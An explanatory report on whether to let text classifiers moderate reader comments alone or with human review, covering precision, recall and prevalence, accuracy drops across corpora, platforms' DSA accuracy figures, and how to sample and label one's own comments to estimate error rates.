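# Human review or automated decisions when a text classifier's accuracy varies by corpus

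## The decision and the figures it rests on

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts written items into categories. Businesses use classifiers where text arrives faster than people can read it, for instance to take down abusive posts or send customers' messages to the right department. A classifier may be a small model that engineers have trained on past decisions, or a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, working from a written instruction. Both kinds make mistakes, but so do people, which makes it harder to choose between automated decisions and human review.

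A company that publishes readers' comments under its articles must decide which comments the classifier may accept or reject alone and which a person must read. The decision depends on how often the classifier accepts abusive comments, how often it rejects acceptable ones, and how much abuse readers write.

Moderators at The New York Times once examined around 11,000 comments a day by hand, and only a tenth of its articles were open to comments, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming*. In 2017 the Times began screening comments with a model that it had developed with Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, from the moderators' past decisions. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) explains that the model estimates the probability that moderators would reject each comment,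 and the moderators read samples from different parts of the range. At its launch the tool reportedly approved about 20% of incoming comments automatically (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022, *No Time Like the Present*). Outside contentious social issues, the share of articles with a comment section rose from about 9% to about 25%, though a comparison of the years before and after cannot prove that the model caused the rise.

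Publishers usually automate moderation because of the volume of comments. According to Gardiner's *It's a terrible way to go to work*, by 2016 the Guardian received some 65,000 comments a day and employed the equivalent of 13 full-time moderators. Each would have had to read 5,000 comments a day to cover them all. The Guardian published most comments first and had moderators look mainly at those that readers or journalists reported (post-moderation), whereas the Times had held every comment until a moderator approved it (pre-moderation). The Financial Times, which had closed some threads because it could not staff them, bought a tool trained on 200,000 reader comments. According to *Keeping the conversation clean*, an article in a series sponsored by the tool's vendor, moderators at first checked all the tool's decisions by hand, and after a couple of months of adjustment it took over much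 of the filtering.

Other publishers must now choose again because Perspective, the free toxicity classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017, shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

### Scores, thresholds and prevalence

A classifier of this type usually gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that more closely resemble those that break the rules. The company picks a threshold, and the software flags every comment that scores above it. A flag may mean removal or a place in a moderator's queue, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

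An LLM can classify text without showing a score. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, an LLM from Anthropic, label news comments as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and counted the first two labels as flags. This method also has a threshold, but it depends on how the model applies the word "toxic", and the user has not set it.

A corpus is the body of text a classifier works on, such as the comments from one newspaper, in one language or from one year. Prevalence is the share of a corpus that actually violates the rules. Whether a comment violates them is a matter of human judgement, which logs of removals or appeals can't supply, as Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. People have to read the comments and compare them with the rules, and they sometimes disagree. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos,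 Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) had five annotators judge 1,500 comments from a Greek sports portal, and on average two annotators agreed on 81% of them. Every measure of error depends on treating some such judgement as the truth.

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the comments that score 0.9 do violate the rules. Perspective's scores came with no such assurance. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that on such a set a score of 0.9 did mean nine violating comments for every harmless one. In a comment section where 2% of comments violate the rules, harmless comments are 49 times as common as violating ones, so the same score would mean nine violating comments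 for every 49 harmless ones, or about a 16% chance of a violation.

### Four counts

Suppose the company receives 100,000 comments, of which 2% violate its rules. Its classifier flags 80% of the violating comments and 2% of the harmless ones. Each comment then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it violates the rules and whether the classifier flags it.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
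|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 (true positives) | 1,960 (false positives) | 3,560 |
| Not flagged | 400 (false negatives) | 96,040 (true negatives) | 96,440 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier treats as violating; in moderation, a wrong removal. A false negative is a violating comment that it treats as harmless, in other words a miss. The usual measures follow from the four counts, here with the definitions that Google gives in its online course on machine learning:

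- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: (1,600 + 96,040) / 100,000 = 97.6%.
- Recall is the share of violating comments that the classifier flags: 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 1,960 / 98,000 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really violate the rules: 1,600 / 3,560 = 45%.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2% for this classifier, even though 55% of its flags are mistakes. The 2% is the share of the 98,000 harmless comments that the classifier flags, which comes to 1,960 mistaken flags.

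Precision is the figure that matters most to readers whose comments are rejected. Meta's *Precision* defines it for Facebook and Instagram as the share of the content the company acted on that violated its policies, and notes that a small decrease can mean a large number of mistakes at that scale. Even at 98% precision, 200 of every 10,000 decisions to act on content are wrong. Outsiders seldom see these mistakes. Rajadesingan found that the quality of the comments the Times published hardly changed after it began using the model, but he had no access to the rejected comments, so he could not have detected a rise in wrong rejections.

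None of this is apparent from the classifier's accuracy of 97.6%. Software that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate on the same comments, because 98,000 of them are harmless, but it would not catch a single abusive comment. Compared with flagging nothing, the classifier gains one correct decision for every violating comment it catches and loses one for every harmless comment it flags, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are right.

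### The same classifier where abuse is common

Now consider the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, on a site where 20% of comments violate the rules. Of 100,000 comments, 20,000 are violating, and the classifier catches 16,000 of them and misses 4,000. It also flags 1,600 of the 80,000 harmless comments. Accuracy falls to 94.4% and precision rises to 91% only because violations are more common on this site.

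The general relation, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for prevalence, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The first term, *rp*, is the share of all comments that the classifier flags correctly, and *f*(1 − *p*) is the share that it flags wrongly. When violating comments are rare, even a small *f* produces more wrong flags than correct ones because it applies to so many harmless comments. For this classifier, that happens when prevalence is below about 2.4%.

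Real comment sections lie on both sides of that point. Guardian moderators blocked 1.77% of the 70 million comments that Gardiner analysed, ranging from 0.80% in the Sport section to 3.74% in Fashion. The true prevalence may be higher, since moderators did not see every comment. In Justen and colleagues' data from one of Germany's largest newspapers, professional moderators, who check each comment before publication, rejected 16,850 of 256,173 comments, or 6.6%. Moderators at the Greek sports portal rejected about 30%, but they were sometimes told to be stricter, for example during violent events. Annotators who judged 1,500 of those comments afresh rejected 22%. If these shares were the true prevalence, the hypothetical classifier would perform as follows.

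| Comments | Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, Sport | 0.80% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 24% |
| Guardian, all sections | 1.77% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 42% |
| Guardian, Fashion | 3.74% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 61% |
| German newspaper | 6.6% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 74% |
| Greek sports portal, fresh judgement | 22% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 92% |

Accuracy changes by about four points from top to bottom, while precision changes by almost seventy. Within a single newspaper, three quarters of the flags would be wrong in Sport and two fifths in Fashion. These figures hold recall and the false positive rate fixed, but a real classifier's rates also shift on new text.

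Precision measured on a public test set is also a poor guide, because abuse may be much more common in the set than in a company's own comments. Of the Wikipedia comments that Pavlopoulos and colleagues used as a second test, 12% are personal attacks, but only because the compilers drew extra comments from banned users. Yue lists a set of conversations from the social network Gab in which 43.3% of the comments are hate speech; its compilers had searched using hate keywords. A company where 2% of comments are abusive should expect far lower precision than such sets suggest.

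Comparing the share of comments a classifier flags with the share that are toxic can sometimes reveal that many of its flags are wrong. In Yue's main corpus of 1.25 million news comments, crowd raters (paid members of the public) judged 7.6% toxic by majority vote, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Even if the model had caught every toxic comment, only about a third of its flags could have been right by the raters' standard. A company that knows roughly what share of its comments are toxic can run this check before anyone reviews the flags.

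### What the figures imply for review

As prevalence rises, checking flagged comments corrects fewer errors for the same effort, while checking unflagged comments corrects more. At a prevalence of 2%, a moderator who reads all 3,560 flagged comments, under 4% of the total, can save 1,960 harmless ones from removal. Only one in 241 unflagged comments is a violation, so searching them for misses would be slow. At 20%, only one in eleven flagged comments is harmless, but one in 21 unflagged comments is a violation, which the site publishes if nobody checks. The site with 2% prevalence therefore has a stronger case for checking its removals, despite its higher accuracy, than the site with 20% prevalence, which has more reason to check the comments it lets through.

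Each of these measures holds at only one threshold, as Google stresses, and a higher threshold tends to produce fewer false positives and more misses. If a higher threshold lowered recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.5% in the corpus with 2% violating comments, wrong flags would drop from 1,960 to 490, precision would rise to 71% and accuracy would rise to 98.7%. Misses, however, would double from 400 to 800. Whether the company should welcome the change depends on how much a miss harms it compared with a wrong removal, but accuracy weights the two equally. The moderators whom Pavlopoulos and colleagues had in mind worried more about accepting abuse than about rejecting harmless comments, and might well have rejected the higher threshold.

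A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to decide whether people need to review a classifier's decisions. The company needs the recall and false positive rate at the threshold it plans to use, and the prevalence in its own corpus. From these it can estimate how many false positives to expect among the flagged texts and how many missed positives among the unflagged ones. It needs those estimates before it can sensibly decide what a person should do about the errors.

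A person can decide every case, as the German newspaper's moderators did. A person can instead decide only the uncertain cases, those with scores in a middle band, while the software accepts comments that score below the band and rejects those above it. Or the classifier can decide every case while a person audits a random sample of its decisions to estimate how many are wrong. A person can also hear appeals from readers whose comments the classifier removed, which reveals some wrong removals but hardly any comments that the classifier wrongly accepted. Finally, a person may have no role, which may be the only option for a portal that cannot afford moderators.

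## How far accuracy moves between corpora, and why

A classifier that catches 80% of the abusive comments on one site may catch a much smaller share on another, even where abuse is equally common. Researchers measure this by cross-dataset testing, in which they train a classifier on one labelled corpus and test it on a second that other people collected and labelled.

The more common test, which is easier to pass, uses a single corpus. Developers train the classifier on part of the corpus and test it on the rest. The test comments come from the same place and period as the training comments, and the annotators judged them by the same instructions, so the result is a fair forecast for more text of that kind. But a newspaper that buys a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments needs to know how it will do on readers' comments, which this test does not measure.

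### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. They tested each of the six two-class classifiers on four corpora. In one corpus, made up of Wikipedia comments, the violating class was personal attacks; in the other three, made up of tweets, it was some form of hate speech. The six classifiers used four designs, from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to neural networks.

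The researchers scored them by macro-averaged F1. The F1 score of a class combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the hateful and the harmless texts, calculated separately so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. A classifier that flags nothing is useless, but it still scores a little below 0.5, because its F1 is close to 1 on the harmless texts and 0 on the hateful ones. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the number of texts in each class, with the scores that Gröndahl and colleagues measured.

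| Test corpus | Share in the violating class | Flagging nothing | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on a different corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, personal attacks | 12% | 0.47 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.11–0.23 |
| Tweets, hateful as opposed to merely offensive | 6% | 0.49 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Tweets, racist or sexist | 32% | 0.41 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Tweets, hate against refugees and Muslims | 17% | 0.45 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.24–0.51 |

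None of the 18 results summarised in the last column exceeds 0.51, and 12 are no better than flagging nothing. The classifiers trained on tweets did worst on Wikipedia comments, where flagging nothing would have scored higher by this measure.

Retraining removed most of the problem. When the researchers trained the four designs afresh on each corpus, the best and worst were within 0.07 of each other on every corpus. A newer method, which adapted a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia text, did no better in preliminary tests. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that model design matters less than the type of data and the labelling criteria. A company comparing such classifiers therefore learns more by asking where the training comments came from than by asking how the model works.

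Three of the four corpora came from Twitter (now X), and the smallest had only 414 hateful tweets. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in their review of such studies, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, that the experiment also varied the classifier's design along with the training corpus. But the retraining results make it unlikely that design explains the drop, and other researchers found drops of similar size.

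Gröndahl and colleagues trained a neural network on one Twitter corpus and tested it on another, in eight combinations. Its macro-averaged F1 fell by more than 30 points (a point is 0.01) in six of them and by about 20 in the other two. Yin and Zubiaga report that in 2020 Arango, Pérez and Poblete found losses of around 30 points for two models previously considered state of the art. In 2019, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck tested BERT, a language model that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples, across four corpora, and its score fell by 2 to 30 points when it moved from one to another.

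A company could tolerate a loss of 2 points, but a loss of 30 would make most classifiers unusable, so it matters which corpora resemble each other. The compilers of the two corpora on which BERT transferred well had used similar search terms to find posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found a group of three corpora whose classifiers scored above 70 out of 100 on one another, but 60 or less when either the training or the test corpus came from outside the group. Caselli and colleagues even found that a BERT model trained on their own, larger corpus did better on a corpus of hateful tweets than a BERT model trained on those tweets. They credited the size and annotation quality of their corpus.

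Nobody has found a reliable way to predict from a description of the training data how well a classifier will transfer to another corpus. Swamy and colleagues thought that corpora with a larger share of abusive posts produced classifiers that transferred better. Wiegand and colleagues thought that explicit abuse and less biased sampling mattered most, and two of their best training corpora had the smallest shares of abuse. Yin and Zubiaga found too little consistency between the studies to settle the question.

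All these experiments used classifiers trained on labelled examples, and none used an LLM working from a written instruction, so the size of the drops can't be used to predict how much an LLM's accuracy would fall. An LLM has not learned one newspaper's or one platform's labels, so it has no advantage on one corpus that it would lose on another. But every company's comments are new to it, so a good result on one public test set gives the company no more assurance than it would for an older classifier.

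### An off-the-shelf classifier on unfamiliar text

A company that can't train its own classifier may use a general-purpose one trained by someone else. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, tested one such classifier, Perspective, for *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024). Ofcom ran Perspective on Twitter and Gab posts that people had labelled as hateful or not, and compared it with HateXplain, a model that academics had trained on other posts from the same collection.

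| | Precision | Recall | F1 for hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 79% | 13% | 0.23 |
| HateXplain | 78% | 78% | 0.78 |

Out of 1,000 hateful posts, Perspective would catch 130 and miss 870, and it would also flag about 35 posts that aren't hateful. HateXplain would catch 780, miss 220, and wrongly flag about 220. A moderator who read only the flagged posts would agree with about four in five flags from either classifier, and would have no reason to suspect that Perspective missed about four times as many hateful posts as HateXplain. Someone would have to read posts the classifiers didn't flag to discover the difference.

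Ofcom did not conclude that Perspective is a poor classifier. HateXplain had an advantage because the test posts were very similar to its training posts, and Ofcom allowed that Perspective might do far better than HateXplain on other text. In addition, Perspective scores toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion, while the test posts were labelled for hate. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of threshold. The test is good evidence that a widely used classifier can miss most violations on unfamiliar text, but it can't show how often that happens.

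People who use off-the-shelf classifiers seldom test them on their own data. Ofcom reviewed research on whether measures such as bans and warnings reduce hate speech, and none of the papers that used an off-the-shelf classifier had tested it on the posts being studied. A company that also skips this test may take a fall in flags to mean a fall in abuse.

The two classifiers often disagreed about the same post. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.39, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. A company can make this comparison on its own comments without any labels. Low agreement shows that at least one classifier is often wrong by the company's rules, but it doesn't show which one.

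### Errors that fall on particular groups

A classifier's recall on one part of a corpus can be much lower than its overall recall suggests. The posts in Ofcom's test had labels for the group under attack, so Ofcom could calculate how well Perspective separated hateful from harmless posts about each group. Ofcom used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

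Perspective did comparatively well on posts about refugees but was more likely to confuse hateful and harmless posts about Hispanic people. Ofcom's *How accurate are online hate speech detection tools?* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that for certain ethnic groups Perspective made so many errors that it was no better than random guessing. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the company cannot fix this by choosing a different one. If hateful and harmless posts about a group receive similar scores, a lower threshold flags more of both.

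Such a failure may barely change overall recall. Suppose that 10% of the hateful posts on a site attack one group, and the classifier catches 20% of those and 80% of the rest. Overall recall is then 74%, only six points below recall on the other posts, but 80% of the abuse aimed at that group stays up. The company will notice only if it measures recall separately for each group.

Unequal errors also occur in the other direction, when a classifier treats any mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Ofcom describes how to find such cases with Shapley values, which divide a comment's score among its words according to how much each contributed. In Ofcom's invented example, a harmless comment receives a high score mainly because it contains the word "female", so the classifier has probably learned a false association. The method works better on single comments than on a whole corpus, because a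 word that names a group may have a high average value only because the corpus contains a lot of real abuse about that group.

Ofcom says these errors may come from prejudice in the training texts and from annotators' training and cultural background, among other sources. Classifiers may also favour certain dialects, so errors may depend on who writes a comment as well as whom it concerns. Readerships differ in their groups and dialects, so the same classifier will do more harm in some comment sections than in others.

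### What large platforms report

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. The first reports on a common template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight social media platforms and tabulates the overall figures.

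These figures allow a check that the platforms did not publish. Write *a* for accuracy, *q* for precision, *r* for recall and *p* for the share of items that violate the rules. Misses make up *p*(1 − *r*) of all decisions, and wrong flags make up *pr*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Together they must equal the share of wrong decisions, 1 − *a*, so:

*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*)

The last column of the table gives the result, on the assumption that a platform's three figures all describe the same set of decisions.

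| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
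| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The recall figures for Facebook and X can hardly measure the same thing. They imply that Facebook's systems miss almost half of all violations and X's little more than 1%. It is not credible that three quarters of what people post on X breaks its rules, so X probably tested its systems on a set in which violations were much more common, such as items that users or software had already flagged. Such a set leaves out the violations that nobody noticed, which makes recall look better than it is. Facebook's 52% may well be the more realistic figure.

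TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the items in the set were violations, so flagging everything would have been more accurate than using TikTok's software. Snapchat reported an accuracy below 88%, which is impossible given the precision and recall it reported. Perhaps it averaged figures from several sets. YouTube's systems found about one in every 670 violating items, and their accuracy of 98.9% is almost exactly what they would have achieved by flagging nothing. For advertisements, YouTube reported that its systems found nearly every violation. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that the figures are comparable because of this contrast.

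Readers can also learn little about any one language from the overall figures. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. (Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but state elsewhere in the same paper that it reported by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is of little use for a country such as Belgium, where people post in Dutch, French and German. Pinterest did not break its figures down by language or country.

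Even a complete set of figures might rest on very little evidence for the smaller languages. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a report by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati at the Danish ministry for research and digital affairs, states that Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, of whom 2,961 speak Spanish, three Estonian, two Latvian and one Maltese. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Spanish speakers also handle content from outside the EU. Still, Meta's figure for Maltese depends on one person if the company relies on these moderators to judge whether its software was right.

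The platforms' figures also combine different tasks. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, fraud, fake accounts and illegal or dangerous products account for 90% to 93% of moderation decisions at X and LinkedIn, while violence, hate and the protection of minors make up most of the work at YouTube and TikTok. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that spam accounted for 46% of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 99% of the spam removals but only 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. A newspaper can't judge how well software recognises bullying from an average so heavily weighted towards spam.

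Trujillo and colleagues found further reasons for caution when they compared the reports with the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. YouTube reported 30 million removals and other actions against user content taken on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The researchers could not tell which record was closer to the truth.

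Older reports do not show a trend either. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an earlier period from April to September gave the error rate as the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country. Appeals reveal mainly wrong removals, so those numbers cannot be compared with the recall that X now reports. For a company choosing a classifier, the published figures are a poor guide to performance on its own text. They are mainly useful for showing what to ask a vendor: which dataset the figures describe, and how common violations were in it.

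### Why the same classifier does worse elsewhere

Much of the difference between corpora comes from the labels, because two groups of annotators may mean different things by "hate speech". Fortuna and colleagues, whose work Yin and Zubiaga summarise, compared the vocabulary of several labelled corpora and found that the posts labelled hate speech in one Twitter corpus had little in common with those labelled hateful, racist or sexist in another. Classifiers trained on either corpus did badly on the other.

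Classifiers have particular trouble distinguishing hateful language from merely offensive language. When Gröndahl and colleagues gave five of their classifiers tweets that annotators had judged offensive but not hateful, four of the five flagged between 60% and 77% of the tweets as hate. Similarly, when the researchers inserted a swear word into "I love you", Perspective's toxicity score for the phrase rose from 0.02 to 0.77. A publisher that tolerates swearing would count such a flag as a false positive, but one that bans swearing would want it.

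LLMs have this problem too. The one in Yue's test seems to have applied the word "toxic" more broadly than the crowd raters did. A company can write its own definition into an LLM's instructions, whereas it would have to retrain a classifier on new examples. The company still has to test whether the LLM follows the definition.

Vocabulary is another cause. A classifier's training data from one site may lack the slang, names and spellings used on another. In the test on offensive tweets, the fifth classifier had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, and on average more than 40% of the words in each tweet were outside its vocabulary. It flagged only 11% of the tweets, so it seemed to do much better than the rest, but it would miss abuse on a site where people write it in unfamiliar words.

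In a 2018 study cited by Yin and Zubiaga, van Aken and colleagues found rare or unknown words in 30% of the violating Wikipedia comments that their models missed and in 43% of the missed tweets. People also evade moderation by misspelling insults or replacing them with innocent words. Some used "Google", "Skype" and "banana" as code words for groups they wanted to insult. Adding these words to a list of forbidden words would not solve the problem, because most people use them in their ordinary sense.

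The form of the text can matter too. The Wikipedia comments in Gröndahl's experiment averaged about four times the length of the tweets, which may have contributed to the very low scores of the classifiers trained on tweets. A change of language is more extreme than any of these differences, because a classifier that has learned only English words can use almost nothing in a Latvian text.

Differences in prevalence also contribute, because precision falls as violations become rarer. The violating class made up 32% of one of Gröndahl's Twitter corpora and 6% of another. On the second, even classifiers trained on that corpus scored no more than 0.70. The researchers gave two reasons: hateful tweets were rare, and most of the other tweets were offensive, which made them hard to tell apart from hate. A company that finds lower precision on its own comments should therefore check prevalence before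 blaming the classifier. If recall and the false positive rate have not changed, a different threshold may help, but retraining for new vocabulary would not address the cause.

A corpus can also change while the site and the classifier stay the same. In a 2016 study cited by Ofcom, Chancellor and colleagues reported that Instagram communities promoting eating disorders changed their language to get around the platform's restrictions. Classifiers tend to lag behind such changes because they are trained on past data. X trains its abuse model on violations it has already detected, and uses hand-written rules about keywords and behaviour to react quickly to new ones. If neither the model nor the moderators have detected a form of abuse, it will also be missing from the next round of training data.

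The rules may change as well. Meta revised its policies and approach to moderation at the start of 2025. Content moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during the year, according to an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. After such a revision, some comments that annotators correctly labelled as violations no longer break the rules. A classifier trained on the old labels will keep flagging them, and a test that uses those labels will count the flags as correct.

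Some of the drop in accuracy between corpora reflects an original score that was too high rather than a real decline. Developers can inflate the score unintentionally if information from the test comments reaches the classifier during training. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Arango and colleagues found this in both of the state-of-the-art models they re-examined. One model's developers had chosen text features using the training and test posts together. The other's had duplicated posts from the rarer class before dividing the corpus, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Gröndahl and colleagues had already failed to reproduce the published results of one of these models using its developers' own code.

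A test set can be too similar to the training data even when the developers make no such mistake. HateXplain was not trained on the posts Ofcom used to test it, but it was trained on other posts from the same two platforms, labelled by the same project. Its recall of 78% shows what a classifier can do on text similar to its training data. If a vendor quotes a figure like this, the company should ask where the test comments came from, who labelled them and when. It should expect a lower figure on its own comments unless the test comments and their labels closely match its own.

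## Measuring the error rate on your own text

A company can measure how well a classifier works on its own comments by having people judge a random sample of them. The sample must come from the text that the classifier will sort, and the people must judge it by the company's rules.

### From a written policy to a labelled sample

The company first finalises the written policy that the labellers will apply. The policy should settle questions that labellers would otherwise answer differently, such as whether swearing at nobody in particular counts as abuse. It also needs a version number, so that nobody mixes labels from before and after a policy change.

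The company then decides which texts the estimate should describe. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) considers measuring a platform's recall over everything visible on the platform or only over what users have reported. A newspaper that wants to know what its readers see needs the full set of comments. It divides them into slices that it will measure separately, such as one policy in one language on one product. Errors often differ by language, type of violation and group under attack, so these are sensible ways to divide the comments.

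A computer draws two random samples of recent decisions from each slice, one of flagged comments to estimate precision and one of unflagged comments to estimate the number of misses. Appeals can't replace these samples, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter, while successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests more wrong removals, but it can't be used to calculate precision.

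The labellers should see each comment with its context, but not the classifier's score or decision. Shuffling flagged and unflagged comments together helps, because a labeller who knows that the whole batch was flagged knows the classifier's decision on every comment in it.

At least two people should label each comment independently, with a rule for settling disagreements. Meta uses a similar method on Facebook and Instagram. It samples content that it has acted on, has people label each item as violating or not, and reports precision as a 95% range. Two people may review an item, with a third breaking ties, but Meta doesn't make clear how often an item gets a second reviewer. If two labellers agreed on 81% of comments, as annotators did on average for the Greek sports portal, a sample of 400 would need 800 judgements plus 76 tiebreakers.

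### How many labels precision needs

Suppose the labellers find that 368 of 400 flagged comments really violate the rules. The measured precision is 92%, but a different sample of 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The company therefore needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval, after comparing methods in simulations of small samples. With *p* for the measured share, *n* for the number of labels and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

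(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a sample contains no errors. If all 30 flags in a sample are correct, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

| Correct flags | Measured precision | 95% Wilson interval | Shows at least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
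| 368 of 400 | 92% | 88.9% to 94.3% | No |
| 1,472 of 1,600 | 92% | 90.6% to 93.2% | Yes |

A company with a target of 90% can't claim to have met it based on the smaller sample, because the result is also consistent with a precision of 89%. Collecting four times as many labels halves the width of the interval, which is enough to determine whether the company met its target.

Before paying for any labels, the company can estimate how likely a sample is to put the whole interval above 90%. If the true precision is 92%, the chance is about one in four with 400 labels and a little under four in five with 1,600. If the true precision is 91%, the chance is only one in four even with 1,600 labels. The labeling cost therefore depends mostly on how close the classifier's precision is to the target.

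The company should report each slice with its own interval and number of labels. With twenty slices, about one of the intervals will miss the true value by chance, so if a single slice looks surprising, the company should take a second sample from it before retraining the classifier. Some slices will have too few flags to measure precision. For these, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, according to its *False Positive Volume*. If the company does the same, it should mark the figure as borrowed, because a borrowed figure can't show whether the small slice differs from the rest.

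### Recall when violations are rare

Misses are harder to count than wrong flags because they are scattered among many harmless comments. In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, 2% of which violate the rules, the classifier correctly flags 1,600 violations and misses 400 among the 96,440 unflagged comments. The company doesn't know how many the classifier missed, so its labellers read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged comments and find four violations. Each sampled comment represents about 96 unflagged comments, which suggests 386 misses and a recall of 81%.

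The estimate is close to the true 80%, but it rests on four comments. For such a small count, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is a cautious choice. It puts the share of misses between 0.11% and 1.02%, which means 105 to 985 misses and a recall of about 62% to 94%. Even this range assumes that the company knows the number of correct flags (1,600) exactly, when in practice it has to estimate that number from the precision sample. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a 2012 paper on document retrieval, adds that an estimate of recall built from two such samples is slightly biased, because it is a ratio of uncertain numbers.

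A larger random sample improves the estimate only slowly. Wei and colleagues calculate that a company needs 865 labels to estimate a share to within a fifth of its value if the share is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, the company in the example would need to label about 23,000 comments, almost a quarter of its unflagged ones.

The company can use its labels better by having labellers read a larger share of the comments that score just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. In this method, called stratified sampling, the company divides the unflagged comments into bands by score, samples the bands at different rates, and weights each sampled comment by the number it represents. For example, labellers might read 200 of the 3,000 highest-scoring unflagged comments and 800 of the other 93,440.

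| Band | Comments | Read | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 200 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| Lower scores | 93,440 | 800 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

Recall is again about 81%, but its interval, which combines the exact intervals of the two bands, now runs from about 66% to 87%. It is a third narrower for the same 1,000 labels. Without the weights, you would wrongly estimate 2,411 misses in all and a recall of 40% from the 25 misses in 1,000 comments.

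Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band. With no misses found in 800 comments, the whole band could still contain as many as 430, so the company can't skip it, even though the classifier gives those comments low scores.

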